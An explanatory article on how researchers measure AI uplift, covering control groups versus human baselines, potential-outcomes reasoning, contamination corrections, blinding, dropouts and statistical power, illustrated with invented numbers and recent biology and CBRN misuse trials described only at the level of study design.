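# Control Groups and Human Baselines in Measuring AI Uplift

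## What AI uplift is and what it is measured against

AI uplift is the change in what people can do when they have access to an AI system. The change can be positive, zero or negative. Researchers measure it in fields such as programming, teaching and law, where people hope AI will improve ordinary work, and in biosecurity and cybersecurity, where they worry it will help an amateur do serious damage. Every uplift figure depends on a comparison with a reference point. This may be a control group, made up of participants in the same study who work without the AI, or a human baseline, which is a recorded level of performance by a defined group of people, such as practising virologists. Researchers can compare a human baseline with results from other studies or from AI systems.

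An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. The task is to find the fault in a failed laboratory protocol. Novices with only a search engine solve 10% of the problems, and novices who also have an AI system solve 30%. Experts without AI solve 25%, and the AI system alone solves 40%. These scores allow six pairwise comparisons, each of which measures something different.

| Comparison | Scores | Question |
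|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI and novices without | 30% and 10% | How much does access to the AI change what novices achieve? |
| Novices with AI and experts | 30% and 25% | Do novices with AI reach the level of experts who lack it? |
| Novices with AI and AI alone | 30% and 40% | Does a novice add to the AI's work or lose some of it? |
| Experts and AI alone | 25% and 40% | Is the AI better at the task than trained people? |
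| Novices without AI and experts | 10% and 25% | How far apart are novices and experts on this task? |
| Novices without AI and AI alone | 10% and 40% | What would change if novices handed the task over entirely? |

Only the first row measures uplift, which is 20 percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. Someone could also truthfully report from the same data that novices with AI beat experts, or that novices lower the AI's score by ten points. Real studies can also allow these different comparisons. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) collected all four kinds of score on biology problems.

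The AI-alone score is needed to tell whether an assisted participant contributed anything or merely passed on the system's answer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They define two ratios using these scores. The uplift ratio divides the score of people with AI by the score of people alone, which gives 30/10 = 3 in the invented task. The synergy ratio divides the same score by whichever is higher, people alone or AI alone, which gives 30/40 = 0.75. The AI therefore triples the novices' score, but novices with the AI still score lower than the AI alone.

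If people working without AI score zero, the uplift ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In small studies, however, the control group can score zero by chance. With 20 control participants and a true success rate of 10%, there is about a 12% chance that none of them succeeds.

AI uplift can be positive against one baseline and negative against another, even across a whole literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The AI systems tested are now old, but the choice of baseline still matters. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. In one experiment, participants had to spot fake hotel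 reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is 14 points above people alone but four points below the AI alone.

The size of such a loss also depends on how researchers set up the experiment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the pooled figures, suggests that part of the loss comes from setups that do little to help people learn. Most of the studies neglected features that support learning, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, but the evidence is tentative because few experiments have varied feedback directly.

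### Uplift as a difference between potential outcomes

Each novice has two possible scores on a task, one with the AI and one without it, and the difference between them is the effect of the AI on that person. But the novice attempts the task under only one of the two conditions, so one score is always missing. When the missing score is the one without AI, researchers call it the counterfactual. The statistician Paul Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (Rubin, 2008) recounts that Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation for possible outcomes in randomised experiments in 1923, and that Rubin extended it to studies without randomisation in 1974.

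Write *Y*ᵢ(1) for person *i*'s score with the AI and *Y*ᵢ(0) for the same person's score without it. The average effect over *N* people is then

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because half of the terms are missing. What experimenters can compute is the average score of the assisted group (the participants who get the AI) minus the average score of the control group:

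$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{assisted}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Random assignment connects the two formulas. If a lottery decides who gets the AI, the control group's scores are a random draw from the scores everyone in the study would get without the AI, including the people who had it. The assisted group's scores are likewise a random draw from the scores everyone would get with it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) shows that the difference in averages is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible lottery outcomes equals the true average effect. A single lottery may still put more of the able people in one group, which is why sample size matters. But the lottery doesn't systematically favor either group, even on traits that nobody measured, such as patience or skill at searching.

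The argument also requires that a participant's score not depend on who else received the AI. This condition fails if an assisted participant passes tips to a friend in the control group.

An average also does not show who gained. In the invented task, the AI raises the success rate from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100. It may have helped 20 people and harmed no one, or it may have helped 30 and caused all 10 who would have succeeded unaided to fail. Both cases produce the same two group averages, and the averages cannot show which is true because no one ever sees the same person's score both with and without the AI.

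Under this definition, the experts' 25% cannot replace a control group. In Rubin's formulation, a causal effect compares potential outcomes "on a common set of units", here the same people with and without AI. The experts' score is not what the novices would have achieved without AI. Subtracting it from the assisted novices' 30% gives five points, which mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of years of training. If the experts had scored 35%, the difference would have been negative, even though the AI had tripled the novices' success rate. To learn what the AI does for experts, researchers would have to compare experts who have it with experts who do not.

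### Control groups, human baselines and prior measurements

Much of the literature calls all of these things "baselines". *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of the problems researchers meet when they run uplift experiments, separates them most clearly. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, an experiment with random assignment.) The paper reserves "control condition" for the comparison group inside a study, used to identify the AI's causal effect in that study. A "baseline" is a reference point that puts the size of an effect in context, across studies or over time. A human baseline is one anchored to what people can currently do or how they currently work.

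In the invented task, novices scored 30% with the AI and the control group scored 10% without it, so researchers can attribute a gain of 20 points to the AI. That gain was enough to lift novices above the experts' 25%, a level that people normally need training to reach. The comparison with experts may matter more to a government worried about weapons, but researchers still need the control group to know whether the AI made the difference. If the novices had scored 30% without any AI, they would still have passed the experts, and the AI would have contributed nothing.

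In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run, or were running, uplift studies of large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). They approached 53 people, starting with researchers who had published studies and asking each interviewee to suggest others. Two annotators coded each transcript independently. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised trials with at least two groups, and the median study had 110 participants. Fourteen interviewees worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company. The interviews are good evidence of which difficulties practitioners run into, but they cannot show how common each difficulty is and provide little information about unpublished work inside AI companies.

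The habit of calling every comparison point a "baseline" is hard to break. Even the team's own interview script described uplift studies as measuring AI's impact "relative to a baseline", where the paper's vocabulary would call for "control condition". Several interviewees wanted clearer conventions and wanted researchers to state both their baseline and their control condition explicitly.

A third thing often called a baseline is the prior measurement, a participant's score before the experiment begins. Researchers can use it to check that the two groups started out level, or to compare people of similar ability. On its own it is a weak reference point, because people change between one attempt and the next. Suppose novices solve 10% of the problems on Monday without AI and 30% on Tuesday with it. If a control group that never had the AI also improved, from 10% to 15%, then practice accounts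 for five of the 20 percentage points and the AI for 15. Without the control group, researchers would have credited the AI with all 20. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, warn that a prior measurement does not replace a randomised control group.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used both kinds of comparison. Non-experts were asked to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and specialists graded the plans. One group had the model from the start. Two groups planned without it, and one of these returned on a second day to revise its plans with the model's help. "Generative uplift" compares the first group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two,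 which serve as a control group. "Revisionist uplift" compares the returning group's revised plans with its own first-day plans, so the baseline is a prior measurement. No group revised its plans without the model, so revisionist uplift includes whatever a second day of work would have achieved anyway and is harder to attribute to the model alone.

### Which reference point bears on which kind of validity

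Researchers judge studies of this kind by several sorts of validity, in a scheme that goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell and his co-authors. Construct validity is the extent to which the tasks, tools and participants in a study correspond to the ideas the researchers mean to study. Internal validity is the extent to which the study correctly identifies a causal effect among its own participants. External validity is the extent to which that effect holds for other people, settings and times. (A fourth type concerns whether the statistics support the conclusion.)

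Internal validity depends on the control group. If control participants secretly use a chatbot, which researchers call contamination, the groups no longer differ as the experiment requires, and expert scores collected elsewhere cannot correct for this. The control group also matters for construct validity, because researchers have to define "without AI". Comparing against a control group with no internet access might make the AI look very useful, but few people work that way, so the result would have little practical relevance.

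Human baselines matter mostly for external validity, because they help readers judge what an effect means beyond the study. They mislead when the people or working habits they were drawn from no longer match current ones. Even a flawless experiment does not guarantee that its result will apply outside the study, since, as Athey and Imbens point out, people who consent to take part may differ from those who refuse. The difference between participants and the people of interest is larger in misuse studies, where researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists and use students or professionals instead.

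### Competing uses of the word

"Uplift" sounds like an improvement, and that is one complaint about it. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer, because not every such study finds that AI access raises performance. Gipiškis and colleagues prefer "treatment effect", which carries no hint of direction. They also found that leading organisations mean different things by the word:

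- RAND, an American research institute, has used it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI.
- The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, has tied uplift studies to the help that AI might give malicious actors. Anthropic's use has a similar focus on CBRN weapons, without a definition of method.
- OpenAI, in a 2024 document on its o1 model, used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, with no human performance involved.

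The first two uses can share an experimental design, but they differ in whose performance counts and what the control group should be able to use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues define "harmful capability uplift" as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the right control group has access to search engines and public documents. A study of office work might instead give its control group the software the office already has.

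In misuse research, the measure of success depends on the imagined attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a lone, low-skilled person with few resources who wants to cause a public disturbance. For that person, uplift might just mean completing a laboratory protocol without new equipment and with limited, poor-quality reagents. The paper argues for measuring success at several points along the protocol rather than reducing a study to one yes-or-no verdict on uplift.

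OpenAI uses the term with an earlier model, rather than people, as the reference point. If the previous version of the AI had scored 38% alone on the invented task, against 40% for the new one, the uplift in this sense would be two points. The novices' gain over a search engine would still be 20 points, and a reader who mistook the two-point figure for that gain would conclude that the system hardly helps anyone.

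## Building a control group inside a study

How well a control group shows what would have happened without AI depends on whom the researchers recruit, how they divide them into groups, what they let each group use and how they count people who drop out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which illustrates most of these choices. Active Site, an American research organisation, ran the trial between June and August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. Of the novices, 77 had AI systems as well as the internet, and 76 had the internet with AI blocked.

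### Whom to recruit

Both groups come from the same pool of people, so recruitment determines whose uplift a study measures. Active Site advertised around Boston and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Zhang and colleagues instead classed people as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. A biology student with little laboratory experience and an English graduate may both count as novices, but they probably need different help from an AI system.

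Researchers often recruit whoever is available. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, includes advice from people who had run uplift studies. Some warned against relying on an organisation's own employees or on people with security clearance, who may know more than many attackers would. Employees may also help one another.

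Participants' skill with AI also affects measured uplift. A study will find little uplift if the assisted participants have never used a chatbot, even if the same people might do well after six months of practice. Researchers can train them, but training only the assisted group might also teach them some biology that the control group would miss. Active Site gave all 153 participants the same four hours of AI training before assigning them to groups.

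### Randomising people, tasks or teams

Active Site randomised participants individually. An independent statistician assigned them to groups using a public source of random numbers, at times the researchers had registered in advance, so nobody could steer a promising participant into one group. The statistician made separate draws for the morning and afternoon sessions, because the two groups worked in separate rooms and each session needed enough space for both.

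Researchers can also randomise tasks, so that each participant does some with the AI and some without it. Each person is then compared with themselves, and differences in ability no longer blur the result. This suits work made up of many short, separate tasks. It would have suited the laboratory trial badly, because participants had to succeed at some tasks before starting others, and because people keep using techniques they learned from the AI on earlier tasks. Such carry-over improves the work done without AI and makes uplift look smaller than it is. The method also needs people willing to do some tasks without AI, and some software developers now refuse.

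Where people work side by side, tips travel, and it may be safer to randomise whole classes, offices or teams. The price is precision, because members of a team tend to resemble one another and each extra member adds less information. For *n* people in teams of *m*, the study is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

people randomised one by one, where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. With 150 people in teams of five and ρ = 0.2, that is only 83 people. Companies that introduce a new tool in stages could get such a comparison cheaply by letting a lottery decide which teams go first. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considered staggered launches an underused opportunity.

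### What the control group may use

A control group "without AI" may still have other tools or help, and the choice of which ones changes what the study measures. In the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, some control groups had only basic internet search, while others had different software or could ask human experts. As one interviewee pointed out, programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, so even a study of such an assistant measures its advantage over some earlier tool.

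| The control group may use | The comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The internet, with AI blocked | What AI adds to the resources people had before chatbots |
| Older software for the same job | What people gain by switching tools |
| Help from a tutor or specialist | Whether AI helps more or less than a person does |
| AI tools already in ordinary use | What a new AI system adds to the existing ones |

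The choice of control group can change the measured uplift several times over. In the invented laboratory task, novices go from 10% with a search engine to 30% with the new AI. Suppose last year's chatbot would take them to 24%. The new system's uplift is then 20 points over the search engine and six over the older chatbot. Both figures are correct. Someone who wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do needs the 20-point figure, while a company deciding whether to release the new system may care more about the six-point one.

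Active Site's control group could use the internet, but not AI or help from other people. Participants had search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and video sites. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging. The assisted group followed the same rules about human help, so the comparison is fair, but it may overstate the value of AI to someone who could ask an expert.

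What the assisted group keeps also matters. Active Site gave its assisted group AI in addition to the internet. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which control students had Google and assisted students had ChatGPT but no search engine. If the assisted students had done worse, the cause might have been the chatbot or the loss of Google.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), proctors told one group of students that they could use ChatGPT or similar tools and told a second group that they could not. The second group had Google, Wikipedia and a college library website open in the browser. The first group includes any students who chose not to use AI, so this design measures the effect of a college allowing AI. The effect on students who use it could be larger.

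The internet-only control is harder to define now that many search engines put an AI-written summary above the results. Active Site blocked these summaries. The researchers who worked with the programming students also switched off Google's AI Overviews, and accepted that this made the search unlike the one students normally use. Leaving the summaries on would be more realistic, but the study would then compare a chatbot with a weaker form of AI. Some evaluators describe their control group as having "2023 level online resources". McCaslin and colleagues point out that this is difficult to arrange because AI has now written part of the web.

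### Enforcing the restriction

Control participants in an AI study can often use AI on their own phones, whereas control patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug. Active Site therefore supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, and logged what participants did. Participants could not take the devices home and were not allowed to study the tasks outside sessions. The researchers had no technical way to enforce the ban on outside study, and McCaslin and colleagues describe after-hours AI use as a particular weakness of these studies.

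Online experiments have fewer ways to keep a control group from using AI. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) describes a negotiation experiment whose interface blocked copying, pasting and dragging on the task screens. This slows down participants who want to pass text to a chatbot, but they can still retype a question or photograph the screen.

Misuse researchers want motivated participants because real attackers may be highly motivated, but a bonus for good results also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, offered adults in Argentina up to 25,000 pesos, about 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, for a task designed to take 20 minutes. The researchers ranked people only against others in the same experimental group with a similar education, so control participants did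 not have to compete with people who had the AI. However, a control participant who secretly used a chatbot could still have beaten those who followed the rules.

Some researchers ask participants afterwards whether they broke the rules, and promise not to penalize them for admitting it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this an amnesty. In Active Site's exit survey, 65 people in the control group said they had never used AI, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it occasionally, and seven gave no answer.

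Evidence from Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay, suggests that self-reports of AI use can miss a good deal. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked about 500 workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. Another 2,000 saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, which concealed their individual replies. The researchers compared the counts for lists with and without the statement about AI and arrived at an estimate of 14%, which is not reliably different from 11%.

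The researchers then examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users and found that 68% had used ChatGPT on a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. Forgetting may explain part of the gap, because the 408 had made about 1,750 submissions each and only 1% of these involved ChatGPT. A question at the end of a single study relies less on memory, but it is still safer to treat the number of people who admit using AI as a minimum.

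The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and the rate in any one control group could be much higher. Published estimates for individual studies run as high as 35%. Five percent of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small control group might contain several heavy users or none.

### What contamination does to the result

The effect of contamination is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the control group's success rate without any AI be μ₀ and the true gain from AI be τ. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI, and uses it as effectively as the assisted group does, the control group scores μ₀ + *c*τ. The difference between the groups is then

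$$\Delta = (\mu_0+\tau)-(\mu_0+c\,\tau) = (1-c)\,\tau$$

In the invented task, τ is 20 points. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, its success rate rises from 10% to 15%. The assisted group's rate is still 30%, so the study reports a gain of 15 points. The risk ratio (the assisted group's success rate divided by the control group's) falls proportionally more, from 3 to 2.

The reverse failure, assisted participants who never open the AI, also shrinks the difference. If a share *a* of the assisted group uses it, the difference becomes (*a* − *c*)τ, and researchers can recover the true gain by dividing:

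$$\tau = \frac{\Delta}{a-c}$$

With 90% of the assisted group and 25% of the control group using AI, a study of the invented task would report 13 points, and 13/0.65 gives back the original 20. Economists know this as an instrumental-variables estimate. It rests on several assumptions:

- A lottery decided who was in which group.
- Assignment affected scores only through the use of AI. This fails if control participants lose heart when they learn that they will not get it.
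- Nobody does the opposite of what the assignment intends, using AI only when denied it.
- "Using AI" means the same thing in both groups. Someone who glances at one AI summary has not received the same treatment as someone who spends an hour with a chatbot.
- The researchers know how many people used it. If a quarter of the control group cheated but only 10% confessed, and everyone in the assisted group used the AI, the correction gives 15/0.9, or about 17 points instead of 20.

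Even when all of this holds, the corrected figure applies only to people whose use of AI depended on their assignment. It excludes those who would have used AI regardless, who may be the more skilled users. The division also increases the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate, so it cannot recover the information lost to contamination.

In the laboratory trial, dividing the result by the gap in AI use between the groups would change it only slightly. All but two of the 77 assisted participants used the AI, and four of the 76 controls admitted using it, a gap of 92 percentage points. Counting the seven controls who gave no answer as users would reduce the gap to 83 points, and the correction would still be small. Contamination could have hidden a large gain only if many of the 65 controls who denied using AI had in fact used it.

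Excluding control participants who break the rules by using a chatbot can bias the measured gain. Suppose that 10 of 100 control participants would succeed unaided, and that 25 of the other 90 use a chatbot. Removing those 25 leaves 10 successes among 75 people, or 13% instead of 10%, so a true gain of 20 points would be measured as 17. If the most able participants were the ones who used a chatbot, removing them would instead make the gain look larger. Hong and colleagues kept the four participants who broke the rules in their main analysis, and excluding them in a separate check did not change any conclusion.

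Moving participants who break their group's rule on AI use into the other group also undermines random assignment, because it sorts people by what they chose to do. In the programming experiment behind *Echoes of AI* (2025), one developer in the group without AI admitted to using it, and the researchers counted that person's work with the AI group's. This was only one person out of 151, so the move can have had little effect on the results.

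### Blinding and expectations

Medical researchers can give the control group a placebo, but participants in an uplift study generally know whether they have a chatbot. Researchers can still blind the people who judge the results. In Active Site's study, participants handed in their samples under codes. Two coordinators who knew the groups collected and shuffled the samples, and the staff who assessed them did not know which group each came from. The statisticians also finished their analysis plan and code before learning who was in which group. Blinding is harder with essays or reports, since a grader may recognise a chatbot's style.

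Participants who know they are using an AI can perform differently because they expect it to help, which is called an expectancy effect. Researchers have looked for this effect by telling people that an AI is assisting them when there is none. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solving word puzzles rated their performance more highly when they believed an AI was adjusting the difficulty, but they made about as many errors. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues gave people a letter-recognition task and found that they performed somewhat better with a sham AI, even when they had been told it would make them worse. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports that a supposedly AI-supported input device raised expectations but changed nothing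 else, including how easy people found it to use.

All of these tasks are short and simple, so the results are weak evidence about eight weeks of laboratory work. They suggest that expectations distort people's opinions of an AI more readily than they affect measured performance. An uplift study that asks participants how much the AI helped is therefore more vulnerable to this bias than one that tests their work. In the Active Site trial, control participants became more convinced over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it helped.

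*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* recommends using a placebo, giving the control group some other form of support, or at least measuring what participants expect. Whether to remove the effect of expectations depends on the research question. People who use AI outside a study have expectations too, so a researcher interested in ordinary use may want to leave them in.

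### Dropouts and exclusions

People drop out of long studies, and they may do so for reasons connected to the AI. If struggling participants give up in the control group but persist in the assisted group, the remaining controls will be unusually able. The standard remedy, called intention to treat, is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards.

In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis as non-completers, and separately analyzed the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The choice of analysis made little difference for most tasks, but for growing cells it determined whether the result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among all participants, 68.8% of the assisted group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded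 (*p* = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). The second comparison shows how AI might help people who persist, but random assignment no longer fully ensures that its two groups are comparable.

Excluding people is safer when the criterion uses only information collected before the AI could have had any effect. In an experiment on fraction problems in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the researchers removed 82 people who had failed all three questions of an easy preliminary test. They had found a difference in skill between the groups in an earlier experiment, so they compared the exclusion rates, which were 11.7% in the assisted group and 12.9% in the control group. Similar rates are reassuring, but the people removed from each group could still differ.

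By contrast, the programming experiment in *Echoes of AI* excluded developers whose code failed its acceptance tests. AI may help weaker programmers pass such tests. The assisted group would then keep them while the control group lost similar programmers, and later comparisons of code quality would make the AI look worse than it is.

### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 assisted participants (5.2%) completed the three core tasks that made up the workflow, compared with five of the 76 control participants (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The trial found no significant uplift in completing the workflow, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

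Other measures suggested a benefit. The assisted group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The same model's estimate for the whole workflow was 1.32.

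The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but the researchers had not planned it before the trial, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. A modest benefit seems most plausible, and a typical gain much above 2.6-fold looks unlikely for these participants and the AI models of mid-2025. Those models already did well on written biology tests, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

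### Why a low success rate weakens a study

The trial was uninformative about the workflow mainly because so few people in either group finished it. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Based on pilot work, the researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power to detect that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also too high.

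The approximate number of people needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The first factor depends on how strict the test is and how much power the researchers want, and for this trial's plan it is about 8.6. Suppose that AI doubles the success rate. Starting from 18.8%, a study needs about 94 people per group to detect this. Starting from 6.6%, it needs about 350. The doubling is now worth only 6.6 percentage points instead of 18.8, and because the formula squares this difference, the required number rises steeply.

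Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which is a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures). That would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%. The trial would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times in three.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 and one of the five without it completed a standard three-day procedure. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of the o1 group would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, in the o1 group by suggesting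 how to write another prompt, so the results do not show what either group could have done without that help.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their procedure was too easy. They argue that very few control participants, or none, should be able to finish, since a study cannot find uplift if most people succeed without AI. They suggest making tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. Active Site's experience shows the opposite risk, since a task that nearly everyone in both groups fails also reveals little about uplift. Scoring each step, as both teams recommend, partly solves this problem. Larger pilots would also help researchers set the difficulty before a full trial.

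### Using prior measurements to gain precision

Researchers can make a comparison more precise without recruiting more people if they measure participants' ability beforehand. Part of the variation in final scores comes from differences in ability that existed before the study, and the earlier measurement lets researchers subtract some of it from both groups. If the correlation between the prior and final scores is *r*, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated gain by about 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a quarter, which has the same effect as adding a third more participants. A correlation of 0.2 cuts it by only 4%.

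*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a well-known example with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It is now dated, since the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. All of them first did a task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The third group made it possible to separate the effect of the training from that of the AI.

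Half of the consultants developed a new product, a task that suited GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group each consultant was in scored the work from 1 to 10. The control group averaged 4.4, the GPT-4 group 5.7, and the group that also had the introduction 5.9. The other half worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4, and on this task uplift was negative. About 84% of the control group reached the right answer, compared with 71% of the GPT-4 group and 60% of the group that also had the introduction.

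For the product task, the researchers analysed the results with and without the prior scores. Including them reduced the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, only slightly for the effects on quality, from 0.067 to 0.065 for GPT-4 alone and from 0.061 to 0.057 for GPT-4 with the introduction. The prior scores were better at predicting how much of the work people would finish. With them, the share of variation the statistical model explained rose from 8% to 30%. The standard error for GPT-4 alone fell from 0.021 to 0.018, roughly the same improvement as adding a third more participants, while the standard error for GPT-4 with the introduction did not change. The analyses with prior scores also adjusted for characteristics such as sex, native language and experience with AI, so not all of the improvement came from the scores. The extra precision hardly mattered for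 effects as large as those on quality, but it is more useful when the expected gain is small.

Complete novices pose a problem for this method because nearly all of them would fail a practical test before the study, so researchers need another measurement that predicts success. In Active Site's trial, a survey of prior biology experience did not predict who would manage to grow cells, but a score one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with nearly double the odds of success. Participants took the reasoning test only at the end of the trial, however, and 26 of the 153 have no score.

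## Building a human baseline that many studies can use

Unlike a control group, a human baseline can serve many studies over several years. Later researchers can make meaningful comparisons with it only if they know who the participants were and how they worked, because those choices raise or lower the score used as "human level".

### Choosing and motivating people

"Human level" on a virology question might mean the level of an average adult, a biology student or someone who has grown viruses for twenty years. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, McCaslin and colleagues think experts usually give the most informative baseline. But a doctorate in biochemistry may not help much with questions about viruses. If researchers let experts skip questions outside their field, the human average goes up. In an illustrative sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, microbiologists score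 71% on questions in their specialty and 58% on another part of the same test.

Researchers who recruit through their own contacts may end up with several people from one laboratory, with the same knowledge and gaps. Small groups also leave a wide margin of error. In the sample report, 15 experts averaged 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 72%, so an AI system that scored 70% would not clearly have outperformed them.

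Participants also have to try, because if they are bored or in a hurry, the human baseline will be too low. The AI will then look more capable relative to people than it is and, in a safety test, more dangerous. To encourage effort, the imaginary experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

### Time, tools and test format

Testing conditions alone can change a human score a good deal. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI) and gave each question two possible answers. Participants saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after the image. The online participants' accuracy was:

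| Viewing time | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat the people who glimpsed the image before reading the question, but only six beat the people who read the question first and took their time. Whether the other seven are better or worse than humans therefore depends on how the people were tested. On one of the ten benchmarks, human scores differed by 24 points depending on the conditions. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and setting no time limit, because this is closest to how AI models take such tests.

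The number of answer options also affects accuracy. When another 33 participants answered some of the questions with the original two to five options, accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower than with two. AI models' accuracy fell by a similar amount, so a comparison between people and models can still hold after a change of format if both use the new format.

Comparing an AI with a human baseline can be misleading if the two took different versions of a test. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory protocols, has an easier version with one correct answer per question and a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one. The human experts took the harder version,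 so comparing their score with o3's 59% gives the AI an advantage of up to 15 percentage points.

Researchers also have to decide whether baseline participants may use AI. Allowing it sets a higher standard for an AI system to meet, but the baseline will soon be out of date because it records what people achieve with that year's AI. If researchers ban AI, they have to enforce the ban, which is no easier than in a control group.

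### Means, medians and best results

In the invented laboratory task, experts solved an average of 25% of the problems. Suppose there were five experts, who solved 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The median is 20%. The AI system, which solved 40% alone, did much better than the typical expert but much worse than the best one.

The best human result also depends on how many people the researchers tested. With 50 experts instead of five, the top score would probably be higher even if the typical expert were no better, so a claim that an AI beats "the best human" means little unless it includes the number of people tested. Comparing the AI's best of several attempts with the human average favors the AI instead. McCaslin and colleagues recommend using the same statistics for both wherever possible.

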